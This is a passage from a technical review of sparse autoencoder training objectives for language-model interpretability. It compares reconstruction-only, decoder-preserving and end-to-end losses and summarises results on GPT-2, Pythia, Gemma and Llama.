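Perfect reconstruction does not determine which directions a dictionary contains. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if activations vary along a single direction and a TopK SAE may use two or more latents at once, infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct the activations with zero error.

The construction replaces the true direction with two others, tilted away from it on opposite sides. Let the true direction be (1, 0). Tilting each of the two by 80 degrees gives (0.17, 0.98) and (0.17, −0.98). The SAE rebuilds the activation (2, 0) by multiplying each by 5.76 and adding them, which cancels the sideways parts. In a space with more dimensions, another SAE could tilt its pair by the same angle along a perpendicular axis. Both SAEs would reconstruct perfectly, but no direction in one dictionary would have a dot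 product above about 0.03 with any direction in the other.

This also affects ablation tests. Removing both latents leaves a squared error of 4, the whole activation. Removing only one leaves about 33, because the other's sideways part no longer cancels. Each latent would look very important, though neither points along the direction that varies. An L1 penalty would discourage this solution, since its code values sum to 11.5 instead of 2, but TopK does not penalise large values.

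Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, asks a related question about information: if two reconstructions have the same error and the same sparsity, can one still predict the same things from them? The predictions come from ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the activation's numbers to a target, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Stack $n$ activations as the rows of a matrix $X$. For any list of target values $y$, the fitted predictions are $K_X y$, where

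$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

This matrix is the ridge prediction operator. It depends on the activations but not on the target, so comparing it with the operator for the reconstructions $\hat{X}$ covers every possible target at once. The distortion for a particular target is

$$d(y) = \|K_X y - K_{\hat{X}}y\|_2^2$$

Deshpande proves with an example that reconstruction error and sparsity do not determine this distortion. The activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction returns (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the other returns (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one latent per activation and have a total squared error of 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a target that is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, the prediction for the first activation is 0.50 from the original activations, 0.69 from the first reconstruction (a distortion of 0.037), and 0.50 from the second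 (no distortion). If the target is 0 for the first activation and 1 for the second, the two distortions swap. They are equal when averaged over all targets, so preferring one reconstruction requires specifying which targets matter.

### How much an omitted direction costs

Deshpande then works out what happens when a dictionary keeps only the directions that best preserve predictions. The exact result ignores sparsity and lets the reconstruction keep any $r$ directions. Writing $v$ for a direction's variance, the cost of omitting it is

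$$\text{squared error: } v \qquad\qquad \text{prediction distortion: } \left(\frac{v}{v+\lambda}\right)^2$$

The second cost can never exceed 1. Once a direction varies enough for a readout to use it easily, extra variance adds almost nothing to the cost of omitting it. In the two-direction example with $\lambda = 1$, the cost is 0.81 for omitting the nuisance and 0.25 for omitting the driver. The ratio falls from 9 to 3.24, but the dictionary still keeps the nuisance because omitting it has the higher cost. Whenever all targets count equally, the second cost rises with variance, so it ranks directions in the same order as squared error.

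To change the ranking, one has to weight the targets. Deshpande calls such a weighting a task prior. If $\omega$ is the weight on the targets that a direction predicts, direction $j$ displaces direction $i$ when

$$\omega_j\left(\frac{v_j}{v_j+\lambda}\right)^2 > \omega_i\left(\frac{v_i}{v_i+\lambda}\right)^2$$

The driver therefore needs more than 3.24 times the nuisance's weight. The formula holds only when the weighted targets line up with the directions of variation. Otherwise, the best reconstruction can mix directions. The weight $\omega$ has a similar effect to $\beta c$ in the earlier example, but a researcher chooses $\omega$, whereas $c$ comes from the model's sensitivity.

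### What the decoder-preserving SAE preserved

The decoder-preserving SAE (DPSAE) adds this distortion to the usual loss. "Decoder" here means a readout fitted to the activations, and not the SAE's own decoder. With $\hat{R}$ for the distortion relative to the size of the original predictions, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\frac{\|X-\hat{X}\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2} + \gamma\,\hat{R}(X,\hat{X}) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}}$$

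The language-model experiments use random targets, so training needs no labels and is closer to reconstruction-only training than to task supervision.

Deshpande tested a task prior on synthetic data in which some weak features formed a protected group. The prior gave extra weight to targets built from that group, and the test used new combinations of the same features. The task prior reduced distortion on protected tasks by 25.3% relative to training on squared error alone, without increasing reconstruction error, and it did better in all ten runs. The reduction was only 14.1% relative to a control that shuffled the prior across examples, so part of the improvement did not depend on weighting the right tasks. Varying the weight 16-fold made little difference and did not produce the sudden switch that the formula predicts, probably because a sparse dictionary does not satisfy the formula's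 assumptions.

The main experiment used the residual stream after block 8 of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on 100 million tokens each, with the same starting weights and data order within each pair. The DPSAEs had 10.6–11.4% lower distortion, and their reconstruction error was no higher. Ordinary training had therefore lost some information that it could have kept without increasing squared error. A larger $\gamma$ cut distortion by about 24% but raised reconstruction error by about 7%.

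The improvement was also uneven. Of thousands of random targets, the DPSAE preserved 67–69% clearly better than the ordinary SAE did, and the ordinary SAE preserved 9–10% clearly better. There was no clear difference for the rest.

Deshpande then inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2. On ordinary text, the KL divergence from the original output was 1–3% lower with the DPSAEs than with the ordinary SAEs. But the DPSAEs did worse on indirect object identification, a standard test in which the model should complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The original model chose the right name 99.7% of the time. In all three pairs, accuracy was lower with the DPSAE than with the ordinary SAE, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points.

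The new loss also didn't make individual latents better at detecting concepts. Deshpande trained one further pair on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and used five latents at a time to detect labelled concepts from 60 families. The DPSAE's average AUC was 0.004 lower, but one pair isn't enough evidence that the method generally harms concept detection.

### Why a refitted readout differs from a frozen model

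Ridge regression fits a new readout to the reconstructions, so it can adjust if the information has moved to a different direction. The model's later layers cannot adjust because their weights are frozen.

Deshpande proves that the prediction distortion is zero for every target whenever the reconstructions are a rotation or reflection of the originals. In the earlier colour example, the next layer takes the activation (2, 0.3), adds the first number to ten times the second, and outputs 5. Swapping the two numbers is a reflection, and it gives the reconstruction (0.3, 2). A new readout can swap its weights too and still output 5, but the frozen layer outputs 20.3.

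The squared-error term in the DPSAE objective is meant to prevent such changes by keeping the reconstruction near the original coordinates. It limits how far information can move but does not identify which small movements matter to the frozen layers. This is consistent with the GPT-2 results, where predictions improved on average but one specific behaviour got worse. Any evaluation that trains a new classifier on an SAE's codes or reconstructions has the same limitation.

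### What the reconstruction error does in the model

Researchers who trace circuits, the small sets of components that produce a particular behaviour, have good evidence that the omitted part of an activation is not harmless noise, so the omission matters for explaining a model.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M and treated each SAE's error as a circuit component alongside the latents. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with its average value and measured how much of the model's performance survived on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". Fewer than 100 components preserved most of it. But when they also removed the errors in the residual stream, performance fell severely, and adding more latents could not restore it. Removing the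 errors at the attention and MLP sub-layers, which write to the residual stream, did less damage. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different way of choosing the components.

Most circuit studies deal with this by adding the error back in. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes replacing each MLP with its transcoder, then adding the difference between the two outputs. The combined model matches the original exactly, but only on the input used to compute that difference, so the correction must be recomputed for every new text. The resulting explanation also includes this correction, which nobody can interpret.

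The errors can also be partly predicted from the original activations. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) did this with a linear map, which explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The predictable part was smaller for larger dictionaries. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity, which suggests that adding latents alone won't remove it.

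Engels and colleagues then added each part of the error back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B. Each part recovered a share of the lost cross-entropy roughly proportional to its size. This is the best evidence here for squared error as a training objective, because it means that larger errors do more damage on average over ordinary text. Engels and colleagues also describe an earlier dispute about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. Gurnee had found that these errors raise the model's loss more than random changes of the same length. Later work, including Lee and Heimersheim's, found no such difference when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another.

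An average over ordinary text can still hide what happens on a particular behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one point in Gemma-3 1B on three behaviours, including subject-verb agreement. It tested how well the combined effects of latents explain the model's behaviour. Reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with the errors in these explanations (correlations between −0.11 and 0.03). *ReSAE* (2026) reports SAEs that explain less of the variance than ordinary SAEs but preserve the model's predictions better when they replace several layers at once.

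*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows how the reconstruction error can take part in the computation even after a small intervention. Removing one latent at one layer changed which latents were active in the next layer's TopK code in 74–89% of cases. A latent just below the cutoff can enter the code at nearly the cutoff value while another drops from that value to zero, even if the activation has barely moved. Typically, the latents that entered or left represented a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation. The reconstruction error changed in the opposite direction and cancelled the excess.

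This can mislead anyone who follows only the latents. Li compared two ways of predicting the new code in Pythia-70M. One let latents enter and leave the active set, and the other kept the original set. Their typical errors in predicting the change in the code were 0.12 and 0.74, respectively. Li then wrote each predicted code back into the model, leaving the old reconstruction error in place, to predict the effect on subject-verb agreement. The more accurate code predicted this effect less accurately, with an average error of 0.285 logits, against 0.146 for the other code and 0.237 for predicting no effect. The problem seems specific to hard cutoffs. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where latents fade in and out gradually, the entering and leaving latents represented a change only 0.045 times as large as the real one.

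Omitting part of an activation can improve the model's predictions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions gave a lower cross-entropy than the original activations. Most of what the SAE removed was perpendicular to the gradient of the prediction, so a small change in that direction should have had almost no effect. But adding this part back raised cross-entropy by 0.33, which shows that the local gradient poorly predicts the effect of removing something this large. Better predictions also do not make the dictionary behaviourally faithful, because it has removed something that affected the original model's output.

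One way to avoid reconstruction error is to use the model's own neurons instead of a learned dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues explained nearly all of Llama's performance with about 200, using a better method for scoring each neuron's influence and measuring neurons before the MLP's final matrix mixes them. On this task, then, the sparser circuits found with SAEs may not justify their reconstruction error. Neurons may still be harder to interpret, since human raters in Marks and colleagues' study found SAE latents much more interpretable.

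### The training text decides what varies

Squared error is an average over the training text, so the choice of text affects which directions a dictionary keeps. If the nuisance in the two-direction example had variance 0.5 on some other text, a dictionary trained on that text for reconstruction alone would keep the driver.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses this deliberately, training SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text only. These SAEs had lower reconstruction error than general-purpose SAEs for the same model, and a linear map could predict less of that error, which suggests they captured more of the structure specific to clinical text. But SAEs trained on narrow data do worse on other text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that unfamiliar inputs activate more latents and often have larger reconstruction errors.

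Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaithfulSAE* that SAEs are best trained on text the model itself generates. They suspected that text unlike the model's own training data produces "fake features", latents that reflect the dataset instead of the model. They therefore gave each model only the start-of-text token, let it generate roughly 100 million tokens, and trained TopK SAEs on the result.

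Stability here is the share of latents in one SAE that have a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in a second SAE trained from a different random starting point. On Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents matched when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text, compared with 13–22% for three sets of instructions and answers, which Pythia had not been trained to follow. On Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text was clearly better than only one of the three. But in each of five other models, SAEs trained on self-generated text were less stable than those trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and in four of the five they were also less stable than those trained on a second web collection.

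Self-generated text did better on other measures. Cho and colleagues counted a latent as fake if it was active on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. SAEs trained on self-generated text had fewer fake latents than those trained on web text in five of seven models, and classifiers trained on them did better in 12 of 18 comparisons. But a latent that tracks something common to all text, such as position, could also be active on random tokens, so the count of fake latents may include real features. The generated text also had gaps, with its opening tokens covering less than 15% of the vocabulary in most of the models.

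The choice of training text helped little in the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. Whichever text Cho and colleagues used, just 9–11% of latents matched between two runs that differed only in the random start. These were modest dictionaries trained briefly, so longer training might bring the runs closer together. Even so, most of the latents in such a dictionary depend on something other than the model and the objective.

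### The case for reconstruction alone

The strongest reason to train on reconstruction is that it doesn't require knowing what to look for. Marks and colleagues make this argument against supervised methods, which need a hypothesis before they can find anything. For example, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. On a balanced test set, its answers matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender.

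Gender and profession were perfectly correlated in the classifier's training data, so training a dictionary on those labels would not have encouraged it to separate the two. The reconstruction-trained SAEs had separate latents for them because the language model had learned from text in which gender and profession were not perfectly correlated. A person inspected the latents that influenced the classifier and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. The classifier's accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

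The same argument applies to an output loss, though less strongly. The sensitivity $c$ is an average over the text used in training. If that text is all arithmetic, a direction that records the language of a text may have almost no effect on the output. An output loss then gives no reason to keep the direction, even though the model would use it when translating. Squared error keeps it if it varies enough. This matters for studying a model's behaviour in situations that the training data doesn't cover, or for finding knowledge that the model has but isn't currently using.

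This makes reconstruction a sensible default for exploring a model, but it favors directions that contribute most to the average squared error, whether or not the model uses them. Omitting a feature that is active on one token in 10,000, with a value of 10, adds only 0.01 to that average. A direction that is active on every token with a variance of 0.02 would therefore take priority over it, even if the model never used that direction. Low squared error is thus weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features, which is one reason critics compare trained dictionaries with random ones. An output loss can lead a dictionary to include the rare feature, but only if the feature affects the output on the training text.

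## End-to-end training on the model's output distribution

End-to-end training replaces the squared error on the activation with a loss on the model's output, so the directions a dictionary keeps no longer depend on variance alone. Braun and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 because they suspected that ordinary SAEs learn more about the dataset's structure than about the network's computation.

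### A precursor that changed the model

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) had already trained sparse codes on a language model's output, but it trained the model at the same time. Its method compares an activation with a long list of vectors, called a codebook, and replaces the activation with the sum of the *k* vectors closest to it in direction. The vectors have no coefficients, so each is either present or absent. The paper puts codebooks at every layer and fine-tunes the whole network to predict the next token, with an added squared-error term to keep the chosen vectors near the activations.

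The fine-tuned networks lost surprisingly little accuracy. With eight vectors per attention head, a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters predicted 46.7% of next tokens correctly on Wikipedia text, compared with 50.5% for the same model fine-tuned without codebooks. But the method depended on changing the model. When Tamkin and colleagues froze it and trained only the codebooks on the same loss, accuracy fell to 31.2%. Training the codebooks on squared error alone gave 28.4%, although in a frozen one-layer model of children's stories, squared error did better than the output loss (51.7% against 47.1%). Tamkin and colleagues had not tuned these variants carefully.

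A codebook network may be easier to read than the original model, but its codes describe the fine-tuned network, not the original. Tamkin and colleagues also trained it to predict the actual next token, which rewards it for correcting the original model's mistakes. Braun and colleagues instead trained end-to-end SAEs to match the original model's output distribution. They can probably keep the model frozen because they insert only one dictionary at a time and give every latent a continuous value.

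### The three losses

Let $a^{(l)}$ be the original activation at layer $l$, $\hat a^{(l)}$ the SAE's reconstruction and $z$ its code. Let $y$ be the model's original distribution over next tokens and $\hat y$ its distribution with the reconstruction inserted. Braun and colleagues compare three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \|a^{(l)} - \hat a^{(l)}\|_2^2 + \phi\|z\|_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\|z\|_1$$

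$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

The local loss is ordinary reconstruction-only training. The second loss replaces the squared error with the KL divergence between the two outputs, so the activation no longer appears in it. All three losses include the same L1 penalty, weighted by $\phi$, which is a sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ divided by the number of dimensions (768 in GPT-2 small). Every dictionary direction has length 1, so the SAE cannot shrink the penalty by using small codes and long directions.

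The third loss adds a downstream reconstruction term. $\hat a^{(k)}$ is the activation at a later layer $k$ after the model has run on the reconstruction, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the whole term. The sum starts at the layer after the SAE, so the loss never compares the reconstruction with the activation it replaces. Braun and colleagues wanted to let the SAE drop directions that later layers do not use, but the term only partly allows this. Because the residual stream carries over from layer to layer, a direction missing at layer 6 will often be missing at layer 7 too, where the loss penalises its absence. They acknowledge that the term may encourage latents of less functional importance.

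### One training step

Each training step first runs the original model on 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each. For an SAE at layer 6, the training code keeps the activations entering that layer and the final output distributions. For the downstream loss, it also keeps the activations at every later layer. The SAE then encodes and decodes the layer-6 activations, and the rest of the model runs again on the reconstructions. The training code compares the two runs to compute the loss.

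The gradient then passes from the output back through the later layers to the reconstruction, and from there into the SAE's decoder and encoder. The later layers are frozen, but the gradient still passes through them, so it reflects how changing the reconstruction would change the error in the output. With the local loss, the gradient starts at the reconstruction, so it doesn't depend on the later layers.

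The colour example shows how the gradients differ. The activation was (2, 0.3), and the next layer computed the first number and ten times the second, which add up to 5. Suppose this sum is the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens. The original model then gives the first token a probability of 99.3%. The SAE's reconstruction, (2, 0), lowers the sum to 2 and the probability to 88.1%, a KL divergence of 0.24.

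| Loss term | Gradient at the reconstruction (2, 0) | Reconstructions with zero loss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error at this layer | (0, −0.6) | Only (2, 0.3) |
| KL divergence of the output | (−0.31, −3.15) | Any whose two values add up to 5 |
| Squared error at the next layer, before weighting | (0, −60) | Only (2, 0.3) |

Training moves against the gradient, so all three terms raise the second number, which the SAE had lost. The KL term also raises the already correct first number, because that brings the sum closer to 5. This part of the gradient reaches the encoder, where the red latent's weights get a gradient of −0.31 times the activation, or (−0.63, −0.09), so the step increases the latent's value. If we leave out the sparsity penalty, the other two terms do not change the encoder at this step and only tilt the red direction towards the missing number.

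The next-layer error avoids the problem here because it compares the two values before the model adds them. A real model's output has tens of thousands of logits, which constrain a reconstruction far more than one sum does, so only experiments can show how much freedom the reconstruction still has.

### Fewer active latents for the same output

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layers 2, 6 and 10. Each SAE had 46,080 latents, 60 times the dimension of the residual stream, and was trained on 400,000 web texts, or about 410 million tokens. Their most detailed analysis compared three layer-6 SAEs that raised the cross-entropy by similar amounts. They counted a latent as live if it activated at least once in 500,000 tokens.

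| Layer-6 SAE | L0 | Live latents | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26k | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22k | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream term | 36.8 | 15k | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed 60% fewer active latents than the local one. The SAE with the downstream term needed 47% fewer and still did less damage to the model's predictions. When the SAEs were matched on L0 instead, at layer 6 and with L0 between 50 and 300, both end-to-end versions raised the cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as the local SAE did.

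The advantage was smaller near the end of the model. Among SAEs with roughly equal L0, the increase at layer 2 was 0.101 for the local version, 0.043 for the pure end-to-end version and 0.039 with the downstream term. At layer 10, the increases were 0.202, 0.131 and 0.144.

The gain does not seem to come from extra computation. Making the local SAE's dictionary two-thirds larger, or training it on twice as much text, made no noticeable difference. However, Braun and colleagues did not run enough seeds to test these differences for statistical significance.

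The counts of live latents are weaker evidence. Raising the learning rate reduced the number of live latents for every loss, with little harm to the tradeoff between L0 and cross-entropy. Larger gradients also coincided with fewer live latents. At layer 6, the average gradient was 0.12 for the local SAE and 3.27 for the SAE with the downstream term. At layer 10, where the downstream term had a much smaller weight, the SAE with that term had an average gradient of 0.24 and 25k live latents, as many as the pure end-to-end SAE. Some of the drop from 26k to 15k may reflect the size of the training steps rather than a more compact description of the model.

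### Training time, later layers and random seeds

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. At layer 6, the local SAE trained in 4 hours 45 minutes on one A100 GPU, and the end-to-end SAE in 11 hours 20 minutes. The gap was widest at layer 2, where the gradient passes through the most layers, and narrowest at layer 10.

Other methods get a similar effect with less compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps a finished SAE and trains small additions to the model around it, which reached a given cross-entropy 2 to 20 times faster than end-to-end training. End-to-end SAEs still had the lower final loss on Llama-3.2-1B, though not on Gemma-2-2B. As with codebooks, the SAE then applies to an altered model. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, left the model unchanged and matched full end-to-end training at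 most sparsity levels by adding the output loss only at the end of training.

A more serious problem is that training with the pure output loss leaves the activations at every later layer much further from the originals than training with the local loss does. To see how much of this difference came from shrinkage, Braun and colleagues centred all the vectors and scaled them to the same length before comparing them. The end-to-end results improved greatly, but their overall pattern stayed much the same, so the vectors also differ in direction.

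The latents also changed with the random seed, which set both the starting weights and the sample of text. Braun and colleagues matched each direction in one dictionary to the most similar direction in a dictionary trained with another seed. Two local SAEs learned similar directions, but two pure end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. Yet their L0 and cross-entropy increase barely depended on the seed, so many different sets of directions can evidently produce nearly the same output.

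Later work suggests that local SAEs are less stable than this comparison implies. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents were shared between seeds in a 131,000-latent SAE for Llama 3 8B. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind used in the 2024 comparison, were more stable than TopK SAEs. Comparing the three losses in GPT-2 small is still informative because the architecture was the same for all of them, but the local SAE is not a fixed standard for judging the other two.

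*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the latents SAEs share across seeds carry most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. The others have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, so much of the disagreement between seeds in ordinary SAEs involves latents that matter little. This is unlikely to explain the pure end-to-end result, because those dictionaries differed so broadly that the differences almost certainly include latents that the output depends on.

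### What the downstream term repairs

Adding the downstream term removed most of these differences. With this term, the layer-6 SAE's errors at later layers were almost the same as the local SAE's. Two seeds again gave similar directions. The term added only four minutes of training at layer 6, because the model has to compute the later activations anyway. But it raised L0 from 27.5 to 36.8, which is still well below the local SAE's 69.4.

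The colour example suggests why this works. Many reconstructions can give the same output, but far fewer also give the right activations at each step before it. The extra comparisons therefore rule out many of the different solutions that training had reached from different seeds.

The repair is incomplete at the SAE's own layer, where the loss does not include reconstruction error. At layer 6, reconstructions with the downstream term were on average 0.56 times as long as the originals (excluding the first token of each text, whose activation is unusually large). They were longer than with the pure output loss but much shorter than the local SAE's. At layer 10, the ratio was only 0.32. Braun and colleagues had set $\beta$ to 0.05 there, against 2.5 at layers 2 and 6, which may be part of the reason. They did little tuning of this loss and thought other weightings might work better.

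Many of the directions learned with the downstream term had a close counterpart in the local SAE, but a separate group was quite different. These may be directions that matter to the output but that squared error misses, or they may reflect freedom that the output loss still leaves in the choice of directions. We can't tell which from the similarity between directions.

### Splitting and interpretability

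Braun and colleagues expected end-to-end training to reduce feature splitting, because the SAE does not benefit from using a latent for a distinction that does not affect the output. They measured splitting roughly, by the average cosine similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. Latents that split one feature usually point in similar directions, so more splitting should raise this average. At layer 6, the local SAE's average was 0.04 higher than that of the SAE trained with the downstream term (95% confidence interval 0.037 to 0.043) and 0.166 higher than that of the SAE trained on the pure output loss (0.163 to 0.168). The local SAE's larger number of live latents did not explain the difference.

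The 0.166 is hard to interpret because the measure would miss two latents that divide one feature but point in quite different directions. This could happen if many directions have the same effect on the output, and the seed results make that a real possibility for the pure output loss. The downstream comparison is more trustworthy, but its difference is much smaller.

Individual latents also give mixed evidence. On a two-dimensional map of the directions, one cluster held latents for words such as "by" and "from". In the SAE trained with the downstream term, each of these latents responded to its word in a broad range of contexts, while the local SAE had separate latents for uses such as "led by", "stop by" and "issued by". The pattern reversed in a cluster that mostly responded to the marker between documents, where the SAE with the downstream term had 48 latents and the local SAE had 2.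 An output loss may change which features split, as well as the total amount of splitting.

To check whether the latents were still interpretable, Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo describe about 200 latents from each SAE and scored how well GPT-3.5 Turbo could predict their activations from the descriptions. The table shows the average score of the SAE trained with the downstream term minus the local SAE's average.

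| Layer | Difference at similar L0 | Difference at similar cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (p = 0.61) | 0.08 (p = 0.0057) |
| 6 | −0.01 (p = 0.71) | 0.10 (p = 0.00044) |
| 10 | 0.03 (p = 0.33) | 0.02 (p = 0.41) |

The paper's main text gives slightly different p-values for the two significant results, 0.0053 and 0.0005. Either way, the improvement appears only when the local SAE has about twice as many active latents, and it disappears at similar L0. The higher scores therefore probably come from sparsity, which the output loss makes practical, rather than from better directions. The scores do support the weaker claim that adding an output loss with the downstream term did not make latents harder to describe.

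### Eight models in 2026

The 2024 results came from GPT-2 small and a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) tested end-to-end SAEs as a baseline on eight models, the largest of which was Gemma-2-2B, with five seeds each. All the baselines were trained on the same billion tokens.

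Their own method, sparse-to-sparse learning, uses the output loss only at the last layer. At every other layer, a dictionary reads the activation entering the layer and predicts the activation leaving it. The first training phase minimizes the squared error of this prediction, with 64 active latents. The second phase uses 32 active latents and trains the dictionaries in order from the last layer to the first. The next layer's encoder, already trained and now frozen, encodes both the predicted and the real activation, and the loss compares the two codes. Information about the output therefore reaches the early layers one layer at a time, without a gradient through the whole model.

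Kaneko and colleagues measured output KL by replacing the activation after one layer, running the rest of the model, and averaging over layers. They also measured what they call causal importance. With the dictionary in place, they set the *m* active latents with the largest values to zero and recorded how much further the output moved from the original:

$$\mathrm{CI}_m = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,\tilde p^{(t)}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,p^{(t)}_{\text{sparse}}\big)\Big]$$

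Here $p^{(t)}_{\text{sparse}}$ is the output with the dictionary inserted at layer $t$, and $\tilde p^{(t)}$ is the output after the removal. The reported score is the average for *m* = 1, 2, 4 and 8. These are the averages over the eight models:

| Dictionary | Output KL (lower is better) | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reconstruction only | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| TopK SAE, reconstruction only | 0.083 | 0.107 |
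| End-to-end SAE | 0.052 | 0.185 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.048 | 0.216 |

The end-to-end SAE had 37% lower output KL than the TopK SAE, and removing its most active latents had 73% more effect. It did better than both reconstruction-only SAEs on both measures in all eight models. This is good evidence that the main 2024 result holds beyond GPT-2 small. But with only one end-to-end baseline, the comparison does not separate the pure output loss from the version with the downstream term.

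In GPT-2 Large, the output KL after removing the most active latents was 0.240 for the end-to-end SAE and 0.193 for the TopK SAE, although the end-to-end SAE had started closer to the original output. The difference in causal importance therefore does not come from subtracting the original KL. Kaneko and colleagues also removed other active latents with similar activation values. In the end-to-end SAE, these had a causal importance of 0.139, compared with 0.191 for the most active latents, so the most active latents matter more than their activation values alone would suggest.

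These results seem to conflict with Lee and Heimersheim's finding that end-to-end directions had no stronger effect than ordinary ones, but they shifted activations along those directions, while Kaneko and colleagues removed each latent's contribution. Both results could hold if an end-to-end SAE concentrates more of what the output needs in its most active latents without finding directions to which the model is more sensitive. This concentration would still be useful for a short explanation of the output, but it is weaker evidence that the directions are the model's own. The output-trained dictionary in the colour example would score very well on causal importance because removing red took away everything.

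Sparse-to-sparse learning did even better on average, although the end-to-end SAE had lower output KL on Pythia-410M and higher causal importance on Pythia-160M. The sparse-to-sparse dictionaries also trained much faster than the end-to-end SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, they took 12.3 hours, compared with 50.0 for the end-to-end SAE and 8.2 for the ordinary SAE. The end-to-end SAE took about six times as long as the ordinary SAE on Gemma-2-2B and about four times as long on GPT-2 Large, so the relative training time found in GPT-2 small does not carry over to these models.

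A control experiment on GPT-2 Large by Kaneko and colleagues addresses whether relevance reduces fidelity. They continued training from the same first-phase dictionaries in two ways, predicting either the next activation or the next sparse code. Predicting the sparse code gave an output KL of 0.046 instead of 0.068, while the share of unexplained variance rose only from 0.137 to 0.142. At least with this indirect kind of output training, behavioural faithfulness improved greatly with very little loss of representational fidelity.

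### When the yardstick becomes the target

These results make it possible to test the answer Braun and colleagues gave to the Goodhart objection. They argued that a better explanation accounts for more of the network's performance, so training may as well optimise for that. The measures they consider worth optimising include errors at later layers, as well as KL divergence and the cross-entropy increase.

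This answer works only if a dictionary that accounts for more performance also describes the model better, and their own results show that this does not hold under the pure output loss. At the same L0, the end-to-end SAE preserves predictions better than the local SAE, but the activations after it are further from the originals. SAEs trained from two seeds also score almost equally but have different directions, so the score gives no reason to prefer either set of directions.

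Dictionaries trained from different seeds can learn different directions that describe the same information. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds something like this in SAEs trained on reconstruction, where individual latents vary more between seeds than the space they span. But this would account for the seed differences here only if the reconstructions preserved the information the later layers receive. With the pure output loss, the later activations are too far from the originals to assume that they do.

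The answer is more convincing for the version with the downstream term. The agreement between seeds is better evidence for this than the small errors at later layers, because the loss directly penalizes those errors but has no term that rewards agreement. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient, since local SAEs also agree across seeds in this experiment, yet they devote hundreds of latents to a direction that GPT-2 barely uses.

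Braun and colleagues tested the SAEs on subject-verb agreement, which none of the losses optimise directly. They used four kinds of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars have", and scored each SAE by how much of the original logit difference between the right and wrong verbs it preserved. A score of 100% means no change, and 0% is the result of removing the entire residual stream.

The results varied widely. On the sentences about secretaries, at similar L0, the layer-6 scores were 93% for the local SAE, 101% for the pure end-to-end one and 79% for the one with the downstream term. At layer 10 they were 78%, 91% and 107%, respectively. Braun and colleagues called the test inconclusive and saw no obvious benefit from end-to-end training. But averaged over all three layers and four kinds of sentence, the pure end-to-end SAEs were 3.6 percentage points away from 100%, compared with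 8.5 for the local SAEs and 7.0 for those with the downstream term. Among SAEs with similar cross-entropy increases, the gaps were 4.6, 6.7 and 6.4 points, respectively. Each score comes from a single SAE, so this is only weak evidence that the pure output loss preserves behaviour best, even on a task it was not tuned for.

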